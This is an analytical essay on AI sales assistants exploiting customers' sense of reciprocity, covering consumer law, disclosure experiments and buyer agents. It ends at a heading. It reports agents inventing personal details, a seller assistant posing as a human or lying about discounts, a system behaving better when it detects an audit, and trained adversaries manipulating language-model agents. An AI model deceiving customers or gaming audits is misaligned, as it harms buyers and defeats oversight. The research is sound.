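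The trust-game experiments offer some support for specific warnings, since people chose more carefully when researchers told them the chance of repayment. A bank that said "eight of the last ten customers who paid this account reported a fraud" would give similar information. But the players were dealing with strangers, and a scam victim may doubt her bank before she doubts someone she has spoken to every day for two months.

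## What consumer law covers

Legitimate shops have to obey consumer law, though scammers ignore it. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, these laws mainly target lies, pressure and hidden information. An AI seller can exploit reciprocity with little lying, pressure or concealment.

Suppose a customer asks a furniture shop's AI assistant about a sofa. The assistant draws her a floor plan she didn't request. It quotes $1,800, although the shop would accept $1,400, and comes down to $1,400 in three steps. It then offers stain-resistant fabric for $120 more, and she agrees out of politeness. If the sofa is worth $1,400 to her, the floor plan $10 and the fabric $20, she has paid $1,520 for $1,430 of benefit. She is $90 worse off than if she had never asked about the sofa, although the assistant told her nothing false.

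The assistant could also lie. It might say that the shop is losing money on the discount, or call itself Emma and claim to have worked there for six years. No court appears to have ruled on a case like this, so the table shows likely outcomes.

| Law | No false statement | Lies about the discount's cost | Poses as Emma |
|---|---|---|---|
| US FTC Act, section 5 | Probably lawful | Probably deceptive | Deceptive if it affects her choice |
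| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Uncertain | Probably misleading | Probably misleading |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | Uncertain | Probably misleading | Probably misleading |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Harm probably too small | Harm probably too small | Harm probably too small |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Lawful if she knows it is an AI | Lawful if she knows it is an AI | Unlawful |
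| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive and unfair commercial practices. The FTC considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something likely to affect their choice.

Deception is hard to show when the assistant says nothing false. A seller doesn't usually have to reveal the lowest price it would accept or how little a floor plan costs to produce. The opening price is legally riskier. The FTC's pricing guides treat a discount from an artificially inflated former price as a false bargain, which would matter if the assistant described the sofa as "reduced from $1,800". The guides apply less well to haggling, because an opening demand is not a claim about what the shop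 used to charge.

The claim that the shop is losing money on the discount is a false statement of fact, and the FTC presumes that explicit claims matter to buyers. The shop could reply that customers don't care about its profits, but its own records might show otherwise. If it had tested the assistant with and without the claim, those records would show how many more customers bought the fabric after hearing it.

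A practice can also be unfair without being deceptive, but only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A loss of only $90 per customer could count as substantial injury, because 10,000 customers would lose $900,000 in total.

The second condition is the main obstacle, since the customer could have said no. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness recognises undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, but its example is selling fake cures to people with cancer. A regulator would struggle to argue that a customer who feels awkward about refusing is in a similar position.

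### Misleading and aggressive selling in Europe

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, a seller can mislead through the overall presentation of an offer even if every statement is correct. The practice counts as misleading only if it is also likely to make the average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken.

The directive lists subjects on which a seller must not mislead. Those directly relevant to reciprocity include the seller's motives, the existence of a price advantage, and the identity of the seller or its agent. The rule on motives matters because people judge a favour partly by what they think the giver hopes to gain. An assistant could therefore be misleading if it says it drew the floor plan "just to be helpful" when the shop uses floor plans to sell upgrades.

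If the assistant never mentions its motives, a court would have to decide whether its behaviour created a false impression of generosity. The three price cuts are the strongest evidence, because they suggest the customer is getting a special deal.

The directive also bans aggressive practices, which include harassment, coercion and undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. A free floor plan alone probably doesn't meet that standard. The case would be stronger if the assistant used what it knew about the consumer to pressure her, for example by repeatedly mentioning the time it had spent on her after learning that she hated to disappoint people.

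Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice show that whether a sales practice is aggressive depends on the details. In a 2019 case about the telecoms company Orange Polska, customers had to sign contracts while a courier waited. The court held that this was not aggressive in itself, but could become so if the courier added pressure, for instance by saying that his employer might give him a bad assessment if the customer didn't sign. In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, which offered customers insurance when they took out loans, the court accepted that cognitive biases can affect even an average consumer, but held that offering the two products together was not automatically aggressive.

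A blacklist in the directive bans some practices. A trader may not demand payment for goods the consumer didn't order, or tell her explicitly that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if she doesn't buy. The shop therefore couldn't bill her for the floor plan, but it could still give her the plan and let her feel that she ought to buy something, which may earn it more than billing her would.

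The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading and aggressive practices. In April 2025, its consumer rules replaced older ones based on the EU directive. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now enforce the new rules without first going to court. Its powers apply to the actions of AI agents just as they do to those of people, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026).

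According to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a firm is as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent, and could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In a marketing example, the CMA says that price reductions should be genuine, so a shop that never expected to sell the sofa for $1,800 might have trouble defending its discount. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but it shows what the regulator expects.

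### Harmful manipulation under the AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

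A $90 loss probably isn't significant harm, even if the assistant lied. A fake investment that takes someone's retirement savings probably would be, but the AI Act is unlikely to deter the criminals behind it. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A separate ban on systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation also requires significant harm.

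The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amendments added two paragraphs to the list of prohibited practices, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that they did not postpone the general start of Article 50's transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act has limited relevance here. It bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but it applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and not to a furniture shop selling its own sofas. It also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers, which would include most sales tactics aimed at consumers, even on a marketplace. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes these limits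 as a gap that lawmakers left deliberately.

### Duties to say that a seller is an AI

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, companies that provide AI systems meant to talk to people must design them so that users learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The company that provides the assistant calling itself Emma breaks this rule. An assistant with a robot icon and the name "ShopBot" might not need a further notice.

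Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The marking helps software detect generated content, but a customer reading a chat would not see it.

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells firms to disclose that an agent is an AI if this might affect people's decisions. People often reciprocate less with machines than with each other, so a shop would find it hard to argue that presenting its AI agent as a human makes no difference.

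The United States has no general federal duty of this kind, although posing as a person can be deceptive under section 5. Several states have passed narrower laws:

- **California:** since 2019, a firm may not use a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive her about the content of a conversation and encourage a purchase. A clear disclosure protects the firm.
- **Maine:** under a 2025 law, a firm may not use a chatbot in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to think she is dealing with a person, unless it clearly tells her otherwise.
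- **Utah:** a firm must generally disclose that it is using AI when a customer clearly asks. Stricter rules apply to some high-risk conversations in regulated occupations.

Maine's law fits the Emma case best. California's law requires proof that the firm meant to deceive the customer about more than the bot's identity, though the false claim that Emma had worked in the shop for six years might provide that proof. Utah's law depends on the customer asking whether they are dealing with a bot, and a customer who suspects nothing may never ask.

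None of these laws requires the assistant to explain why it gave her a floor plan. She could know it is an AI and still believe its price cuts were costly concessions.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, while keeping the directive's substance. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply from 12 months after the act enters into force. Under the timetable cited alongside comments from Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) in *Digitalregeln*, they would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

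Article 10 would ban any trader from designing or operating an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Its wording is much the same as the Digital Services Act's, but it would also cover a furniture shop's own website. It might cover an AI assistant that says nothing false, depending on what courts count as manipulation.

Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the blacklist in the proposed Digital Fairness Act has 62 practices, ten of them dark patterns. One is presenting the refusal of an offer as the wrong choice. This could cover a button reading "No, I only came for the free plan", but might not cover a polite reminder of a favour the user has received.

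The proposal also clarifies that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A companion app that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye could therefore break the rules even if it never asks them to buy anything.

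The draft offers less help to ordinary adults who are easily influenced. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the draft's vulnerability test would cover a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a person's judgement. That might include a recent bereavement, but almost certainly not a habit of returning favours. The specific ban on harmful personalised pricing would apply only when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. A shop could therefore hold out for a higher price from customers who readily match its concessions, unless this broke the general rules.

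Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for consumers. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some purchases or none. If the provider receives payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest, the software must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting they chose. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) says Article 26 would also apply to a retailer's own shopping assistant. It would not apply to an assistant that only chats, because it can't make purchases.

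Such agents have already led to litigation in the United States, where Amazon tried to block a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. A federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction against the agent in 2026. According to Legal 500, the court held, on the evidence before it, that the user directing the agent was the person accessing Amazon's systems for the purposes of the main US computer-misuse law.

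### What regulators have punished

In the best-known dark-pattern case of recent years, the FTC sued Amazon in 2023 over the kind of conduct regulators find easiest to prove. It alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people in its Prime subscription without their informed consent and made cancelling needlessly difficult. Amazon settled in September 2025, days after the trial began, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, for which about 35 million customers may be eligible.

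The settlement also required a clear button for declining Prime and barred Amazon from using a label that made customers say they didn't want free shipping. Such a label is close to confirm-shaming, but the case rested mainly on hidden terms and obstructed cancellation. The FTC relied on section 5 and a law about online subscriptions.

Epic Games agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million over unwanted purchases in its game Fortnite. The FTC alleged that confusing buttons led players to buy items by accident, for example while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. The company also locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card providers.

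In both cases, many customers said they had never meant to buy. The sofa customer meant to buy the fabric and knew the price. A regulator would have to show that she agreed because she felt indebted, and that the shop was to blame for that feeling. Chat records might help, especially if they showed that the shop had tested reminders of its generosity. Without them, the sale would look like any other upgrade.

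### Changing her mind later

A right to cancel avoids this problem because the customer doesn't have to prove anything. In the EU, someone who buys goods online usually has 14 days after delivery to withdraw without giving a reason. UK consumers have a similar right. Since June 2026, EU law has also required online traders to offer a function on their websites that lets customers withdraw.

U.S. federal law gives buyers no general right to return an online purchase. The FTC's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three business days to cancel certain sales made at their home or at a seller's temporary location, such as a hotel room. The FTC designed the rule for door-to-door selling, and it doesn't cover purchases made entirely online.

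If the customer accepted the fabric mainly out of embarrassment, she should find it easier to cancel a day later, when no friendly assistant is waiting for an answer, than to refuse at the time. Research on the door-in-the-face technique gives some support to this idea, since people who agreed to a request often didn't carry it out.

But she first has to realise she made a mistake. She may still like the assistant, or have persuaded herself that stain-resistant fabric was sensible. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, which wasn't about debt, most of the e-book readers kept their choice even after learning which books were sponsored.

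Returning a sofa is also much harder than returning a book. The customer can't return the fabric alone. If she returns the whole sofa, she gets back $1,520 but gives up a sofa worth $1,420 to her, so she gains $100. If she has to pay $80 for shipping, she gains only $20 and has to start looking for another sofa.

The EU right to withdraw doesn't cover goods made to a customer's own specifications, so an assistant that persuades someone to order a sofa cut to fit an awkward corner could leave them without that right. People who pay for a service and ask for it to start immediately may owe for the part they have received if they withdraw, and they lose the right once the trader has fully performed the service.

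A pause before the upgrade could work better than a right to cancel afterwards. Italy's competition authority wanted Compass Banca to leave seven days between a customer signing a loan and signing an insurance policy. The Court of Justice accepted that an authority may require a reasonable gap once it has found a practice unfair, unless a less restrictive measure would work. A similar gap would let the sofa customer consider the fabric after the conversation ended, without having to cancel a purchase.

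Free trials raise a related problem, because customers often keep paying out of inertia. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, welcomes the proposed requirement that consumers receive a reminder and expressly confirm before a free trial becomes a paid contract. He also warns, in comments written with colleagues, that the requirement would not cover trials costing a token €1. A firm could avoid the rule by charging that amount.

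### Should the law treat software differently?

Few people object to laws against lying about discounts, but people disagree about whether the law should restrict ordinary salesmanship, such as giving a customer free help and then asking her to buy something.

DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, argues that existing EU consumer law is enough. It says the law rests on broad principles designed to adapt to new practices and already covers manipulative design and false urgency. In its view, a new act would duplicate these rules and reflect a mistaken belief that technology companies need special treatment.

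There is a good case for treating salespeople and software alike. A salesperson may draw a floor plan, lower the price and suggest better fabric, and many customers are glad of the help. If the law banned software from doing the same, shops might switch to more expensive help or offer none. Customers may also feel less indebted to an AI than to a person, so a special rule for AI could restrict the less persuasive seller.

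Those who want stricter rules reply that firms now know far more about consumers than consumers know about them. DSA Observatory (2026) proposes stating explicitly that a trader who exploits this imbalance, or a person's vulnerability online, breaches the duty of professional diligence. A regulator could then act without identifying a lie. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights welcomes much of the Commission's proposal but argues that it still leaves too much responsibility with users. Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's estimate that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers. Because the estimate covers the whole package, little can be inferred from it about reciprocity.

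The practical argument for treating software differently is that cost and conscience used to limit what salespeople did. If software removes those limits, a tactic that was once too expensive to use widely could become routine, even if no single conversation looks worse than before.

It is hard to write a rule that stops this without also stopping useful help. Suppose the assistant gives 100 customers a floor plan worth $10 to each, and ten of them then lose $100 each by buying fabric out of politeness. The customers gain $1,000 from the plans and lose $1,000 on the fabric. If more than ten buy out of politeness, a ban would help customers as a group. If fewer than ten do, a ban would leave them worse off, provided it led the shop to stop drawing plans.

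Nobody has measured that number for an AI seller. Until someone does, the case for enforcing the rules against false motives, invented discounts and fake people is stronger than the case for banning free help followed by a sales pitch. A rule could let the shop draw the plan but make it wait a day before offering the fabric. This would preserve most of the benefit, though the delay would annoy some customers who really wanted the fabric.

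## Disclosure, limits on sellers and agents for buyers

Laws that make AI sellers identify themselves assume that people are more careful with a machine. Experiments suggest that people are more careful, but that they also pass up exchanges that would have benefited them. Regulators and firms could instead limit what the seller's software does, and customers could use their own software to negotiate with it.

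### Sales calls from bots

*Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) describes a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received a tightly scripted sales call from either a chatbot or a person, chosen at random. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves as bots sold as well as proficient salespeople and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation began, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%.

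Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it, and they bought less because they thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute this to prejudice, because the bot was equally competent whether or not customers knew what it was. The fall in purchases doesn't measure lost reciprocity, since these were scripted sales calls rather than offers of help.

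A shop that disclosed its use of AI probably wouldn't lose four fifths of its sales today, because the effect was smaller among customers who had used AI before, and many more people now have. In 2026, Javo, the sales agent that told shoppers it was an AI, sold to about the same share of the people it chatted with as human staff did. Those people had chosen to chat, whereas the earlier customers had answered a sales call. Tannenbaum didn't compare Javo with a version that hid that it was an AI, so disclosure may still have reduced its sales. People in Dvorak's recent games still treated ChatGPT worse when they knew it was making the decisions.

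Disclosure also reduced sales less when it came late in the call. Late disclosure suits a seller because the customer may already feel indebted by then. The furniture shop's assistant could draw the floor plan and ask about the customer's dog, then mention that it is an AI just before she pays. A disclosure rule needs to specify when the customer must be told, as well as what she must be told.

### Disclosure also discourages useful cooperation

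In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot. To separate the effect of the partner from the effect of people's beliefs about it, they told about half of the players the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite. The bot rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished prolonged defection.

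People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot and 41% with other people. But believing that a partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, whether or not the belief was true. A bot that passed as human therefore received more cooperation than a real person did, but it lost this advantage if it disclosed that it was a bot.

Believing that their partner was a bot made no significant difference in the first round. From the second round, people cooperated less with a supposed bot even if it had just cooperated with them, and the gap remained after 50 rounds. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human, but they behaved much the same as people who hadn't received this advice.

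Distrust also lowered the players' own earnings, because this bot was worth cooperating with. Those who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58). The same distrust would have protected them against an algorithm like MAX, which won trust in order to keep the money.

Customers can't learn from a disclosure that an assistant is a machine whether it exploits their politeness. Suppose that 30 of a shop's customers would buy an upgrade from an assistant they took for a person. Twenty of them gain $50 each, and the other ten buy out of politeness and lose $90 each, so customers gain $100 as a group. If disclosure prevents four fifths of both kinds of purchase, the gain falls to $20. If it prevents only four fifths of the polite purchases, the gain rises to $820. The customers in the sales-call experiment bought less because they doubted the bot's knowledge and empathy,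 and such doubts would put people off good upgrades as well as bad ones.

Disclosure may also do little for people who have to trust first. In Karpus and colleagues' trust game, people trusted an AI about as often as a person and were less generous only when it was their turn to repay. If a notice has the same effect on customers, it would help one who has received a free floor plan more than one who is about to pay a deposit, because it would reduce what they repay but not what they risk.

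Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ask whether people might agree to let some machines hide that they are machines, much as orchestras hold auditions behind a screen. They would have to agree in advance, because a bot can't ask for permission to pass as human without giving itself away. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, commenting on the experiment in Nature Middle East (2019), hoped people would have a right to know they are dealing with a machine in most situations, and at least wherever they could suffer material or psychological harm. By that standard, shoppers should be told when a seller is a bot, because the shop's software works for the shop.

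### When honesty pays the machine

An AI seller may have its own reasons to disclose. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) models a population of people who play the ultimatum game with each other and with a minority of artificial agents. The people copy whoever earns more. To make everyone fairer, the agents accept generous offers more often than stingy ones, and they offer each person the least they expect that person to accept, which rewards people for demanding more.

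Without the agents, people in the model end up offering nothing and accepting any offer. Once the agents are added, the population can settle in one of three states. Everybody may become fairer, the agents may have no effect, or people may make fair offers to the agents but refuse offers from each other, an unintended result.

Cimpeanu and Stewart then let people in their model behave differently when they know that a partner is artificial. Each extra person who knows changes the agent's earnings by the same average amount, so the agent does best by telling everyone or telling no one. Which is better depends partly on how well the agent can guess what people will accept, because Cimpeanu and Stewart assume that an agent can guess better once it has disclosed that it is artificial.

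For example, suppose an agent is dividing $10 with a woman and has to guess the least she will accept. If it guesses too low, both get nothing. She will accept $4 if she thinks the agent is human. If she knows it is a machine, she demands $4.50, but the agent makes a fifth fewer wrong guesses.

| Share of right guesses while hidden | Average earnings if it hides | Average earnings if it discloses |
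|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3.00 | $3.30 |
| 90% | $5.40 | $5.06 |

With these numbers, disclosing the agent earns more than hiding it only if the hidden agent would guess right less than about 69% of the time. Sellers would therefore have less reason to disclose as their software gets better at reading customers, although other assumptions can reverse this.

In a second game, players repeatedly choose whether to give something up so that the other player gains more. Disclosure usually left an agent with fewer strategies that would keep people cooperating. These results come from equations and simulations in which agents deceive people only to make them act more fairly. A shop's software has no such aim, so the model is better evidence about when disclosure has a downside than about how much harm hiding does.

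### What the seller's software is rewarded for

A shop could change the goal its software is trained to pursue. Dezfouli and colleagues showed that changing the reward can make the same training method promote fairness, but they based that reward on the gap between two known sums of money. A shop doesn't know what a protection plan is worth to a customer, so it can't calculate a similar gap.

A shop could reward its AI sales assistant only for the sales that customers keep. Suppose one version of a furniture shop's assistant reminds people of their free floor plan and sells 140 protection plans to 1,000 customers, while a plainer version sells 90. The next day, the shop writes to all the buyers, tells them how seldom people claim on the protection plan and offers a one-click refund. If 70 of the first version's buyers and ten of the plainer version's buyers accept, the first version has 70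 lasting sales and the plainer one has 80. The shop would then choose the plainer version, although it would have chosen the first if it rewarded every sale.

This would miss customers who never realise they overpaid, and few of the readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment gave up a sponsored book after learning of the sponsorship. Software rewarded for lasting sales could also learn to discourage refunds, for instance by telling a customer how pleased it is that she chose the plan, so the refund offer would have to come from a system the assistant can't influence. A shop that adopts the scheme loses half the sales from its most profitable version, so few shops are likely to adopt it unless a regulator or a competitor makes them.

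Limits on instructions are simpler, and some evidence suggests that instructions matter. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, instructions to promote sponsored books more than doubled the share of people who chose one. But an instruction that changes only the tone may matter much less. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where AI agents traded employees' belongings, some people told their agents to bargain hard. Their items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher, which explained almost all of the difference. Hard bargainers didn't pay significantly less as buyers either. A ban on pushy language might therefore leave prices unchanged.

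### Invented costs and feelings

A shop could forbid its assistant to invent anything that makes a favour look bigger than it is. Claims about money are easy to check. If the assistant writes that the shop loses $50 on a sofa at this price, a second program can compare the claim with the shop's records before the customer sees it. The program can't check in this way whether the assistant is disappointed or worn out, so the safest rule would bar the assistant from claiming any feelings, hardship or effort.

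A rule in the instructions may not be enough, because language models sometimes invent personal details without being told to. In Project Deal, one employee's agent was arranging for a colleague to spend a day with her dog. The other agent claimed it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. A sales agent could make the same kind of mistake and claim to have rent to pay.

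The rule would also cover harmless play. Another employee, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. It answered a $75 listing for an old folding bike by pleading poverty, wiping away a tear and offering $55. The seller's agent proposed $65, and they settled there. The pleading doesn't seem to have changed the price, since $65 is halfway between the listing price and the offer, and no one was likely to think the cowboy was real.

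A ban on inventing favors still allows an assistant to remind buyers of real ones. For example, an assistant that has drawn three floor plans for a buyer can truthfully mention all three just before it offers a protection plan.

### Separating help from selling

Reminding buyers of earlier help has little effect if the assistant that helped them never asks for anything. The shop could use one assistant only to draw floor plans, and sell upgrades through a plain checkout page or a different assistant that can't see the earlier conversation.

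Fogg and Nass's experiment is the closest test. People did only a little over half as much work for an identical computer as for the one that had helped them. If upgrades worked the same way, separating the two roles would remove nearly half of what people gave, but this estimate rests on a small 1997 experiment with inconsistent statistics. Separation may also have less effect in a shop. The second computer in the experiment had not helped anyone, whereas both assistants would carry the shop's name, and a customer may feel that she owes the shop.

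Customers would also lose some good advice under this separation. An assistant with information about a customer's two dogs and white sofa is better placed than the checkout page to suggest washable fabric. A shop could keep most of this advice by letting the first assistant say which fabrics suit homes with dogs, without naming a price or asking for a decision.

### Games as a test before release

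A shop or regulator could also play trust and bargaining games against a sales system before customers meet it. The trust game needs little adaptation:

1. The tester gives the system the shop's real instructions and reward, and casts it as the trustee for ten rounds.
2. Simulated investors, built from records of how people play, send it money.
3. The tester compares what investors have at the end with the 200 units they would have kept by sending nothing.

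The last few rounds would reveal a system that repays well at first and then keeps everything. In the bargaining game, some simulated buyers would match each of the seller's concessions and others would ignore them. A seller that learned to start at a higher price or concede more slowly with the buyers who matched its concessions would be profiting from reciprocity.

Researchers have built most of the parts of such a test for other purposes. Zhang and colleagues trained an algorithm to exploit language models in the ten-round game, but cast the models as investors. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) showed GPT-4.1 how one earlier pair had played, then had it play a single round as the trustee. Their predictions of how much it would return correlated at 0.82 with what it did return, but predictions that assumed it had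 no prior expectations did almost as well, at 0.79. Most of what looked like the model's character was therefore a response to the example it had seen. A tester who shows a sales system a generous example could get a flattering result.

An audit can also fail because the software detects that the game is a test and behaves better than it would in a shop, or because the shop changes the instructions a week later. A ten-round game also can't reveal a system that waits for a customer's one large purchase before exploiting them, unless the tester raises the stakes partway through.

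### Software that bargains for the buyer

A buyer's agent is software that searches, bargains or buys on a consumer's behalf. It could pass the free floor plan on to the consumer and turn down the protection plan without embarrassment. It could also ignore a seller's concessions. In the earlier lamp example, a buyer who makes no concessions in return pays $100 whether the seller opens at $140 or $180, provided the seller will accept that price.

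Anthropic tested such agents in December 2025 with 69 employees in its San Francisco office, giving each $100 to spend. Its model, Claude, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents based on Claude then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting the employees. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and employees brought in the goods, including snowboards and ping-pong balls, to exchange them.

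The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Across 161 items that sold in more than one version, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large, since the median price was $12. One buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was selling it and $65 for the same bike when Opus was.

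People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred their Opus results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. A customer whose agent bargains badly may therefore be as unaware that she overpaid as one who bought fabric out of politeness.

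People can also pass their own manners on to their agents. One employee told his agent that he wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and not as a haggler. Such instructions had little measurable effect in this market, but a customer who finds bargaining rude could tell her agent not to haggle and lose much of what it might have saved her. The experiment provides little evidence about commercial sellers, because everyone in it was a colleague and no agent was working for a firm.

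### Unequal agents

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a setting closer to retail shopping. Nine language models bargained with each other over cars, electronics and homes with real retail prices. The seller's agent had an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Each agent's goal was to get the best price for its own side.

The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's. When the weakest model, GPT-3.5, was the seller, switching the buyer's model changed the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, switching the seller's model changed it by 14.9 points. In Project Deal, by contrast, a better model was worth about as much to a buyer as to a seller. The difference may arise because only the seller in Zhu and colleagues' experiment knew what the product had cost, an advantage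 most shops also have. If the result holds for newer models, a customer can't fully protect herself by paying for a better agent, because the shop's choice of agent affects the price more than hers.

Buyers' agents also sometimes went over budget or offered more than the retail price, and sellers' agents sometimes accepted less than the wholesale cost. Other agents kept haggling without reaching a deal.

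Agents with larger budgets also conceded more readily, although all of them had instructions to get the lowest price. They seem to have treated the budget partly as a guide to what was reasonable, not just as a limit. A customer who can afford $1,800 for a sofa but expects to pay about $1,400 may do better to give her agent the lower figure and raise it only if no seller accepts. She might then miss a sofa she would gladly have bought at $1,500.

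### Trust in the buyer's own software

No one has established that software has feelings of debt that can be exploited, as a person's can. But language models are trained on human writing, and their behavior in trust games reflects something like human expectations.

Yan and colleagues measured how much repayment 20 models expect in a trust game. They showed each model five past exchanges and asked what share of the money the next trustee would return. They used its answer to generate five new exchanges, showed it those, and repeated this 30 times. Because each round passes on so little evidence, the answers drift from the starting examples towards the model's prior expectations. GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to the behaviour of real trustees, who return 37% on average. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected less. GPT-4.1's expectations also changed with the description of the player, and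 the player's perceived warmth and competence predicted these changes well. If a buyer's agent judges sellers in the same way, a shop could gain by giving its assistant a warm manner, even when no human reads the conversation.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an opponent could exploit such expectations. They recorded how four models invest in the ten-round trust game, trained a profit-maximising trustee against a simulation of each model, and then had the trustee play the model itself. The trustee made 377 units from GPT-3.5, compared with the 273 that MAX made from people. GPT-3.5 would have lost money overall unless it sent nearly 190 of its 200 units.

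Newer models did better. Gemini-1.5 finished with 224 units and its opponent with 205, so it gained 24 by playing. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 also finished ahead of their opponents, but by rarely sending much. This caution worked against them when they met a trustee trained to be fair. When people played that trustee, both sides earned a lot, while the two cautious models kept cutting their investments and earned little. Trusting no one protects an agent from betrayal but also makes it miss deals in which both sides would gain.

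Models that were robust to one kind of manipulation were vulnerable to another. Zhang and colleagues presented the choice between two options as a search for gold on two planets, and an algorithm again controlled when each option gave a reward.

| Model | Chose the algorithm's preferred option before training against it | Chose it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
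| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

People facing a similar algorithm chose the option it steered them toward 70% of the time. The three stronger models were easier to steer because they settled on an option soon after it gave a reward and seldom tried the other again. An online seller could try to exploit this by offering an agent a few excellent deals and then raising its prices. All four models are old, so the figures matter less than the method, which anyone could repeat on a current shopping agent.

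Training a model on text about people can also change how much it trusts them. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on thousands of invented articles about how people use AI. Users mostly wanted to help others in one set of articles and to exploit them in another. Each copy then had $10 to invest with a partner whose record showed that he had returned very little in ten exchanges.

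The copy that had read about exploitative users sent this partner an average of $0.08. The same copy sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return. It seems to have reacted to being cheated by a person rather than to losing money, much as Falk and colleagues' participants punished far more when a person chose the outcome than when dice did. An investor who cared only about money would have sent nothing in either case.

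After only three bad exchanges, both copies sent the exploitative partner nothing, but after a longer record of cheating, the copy that had read about helpful users sent $4.30. Kumar and colleagues don't explain why the longer record made this copy more trusting, but the result suggests that testing a shopping agent with a few short examples may miss how it behaves later. The two groups of articles were far more one-sided than ordinary training text, and only some of the effects were the same in a second open model.

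### Fake deals

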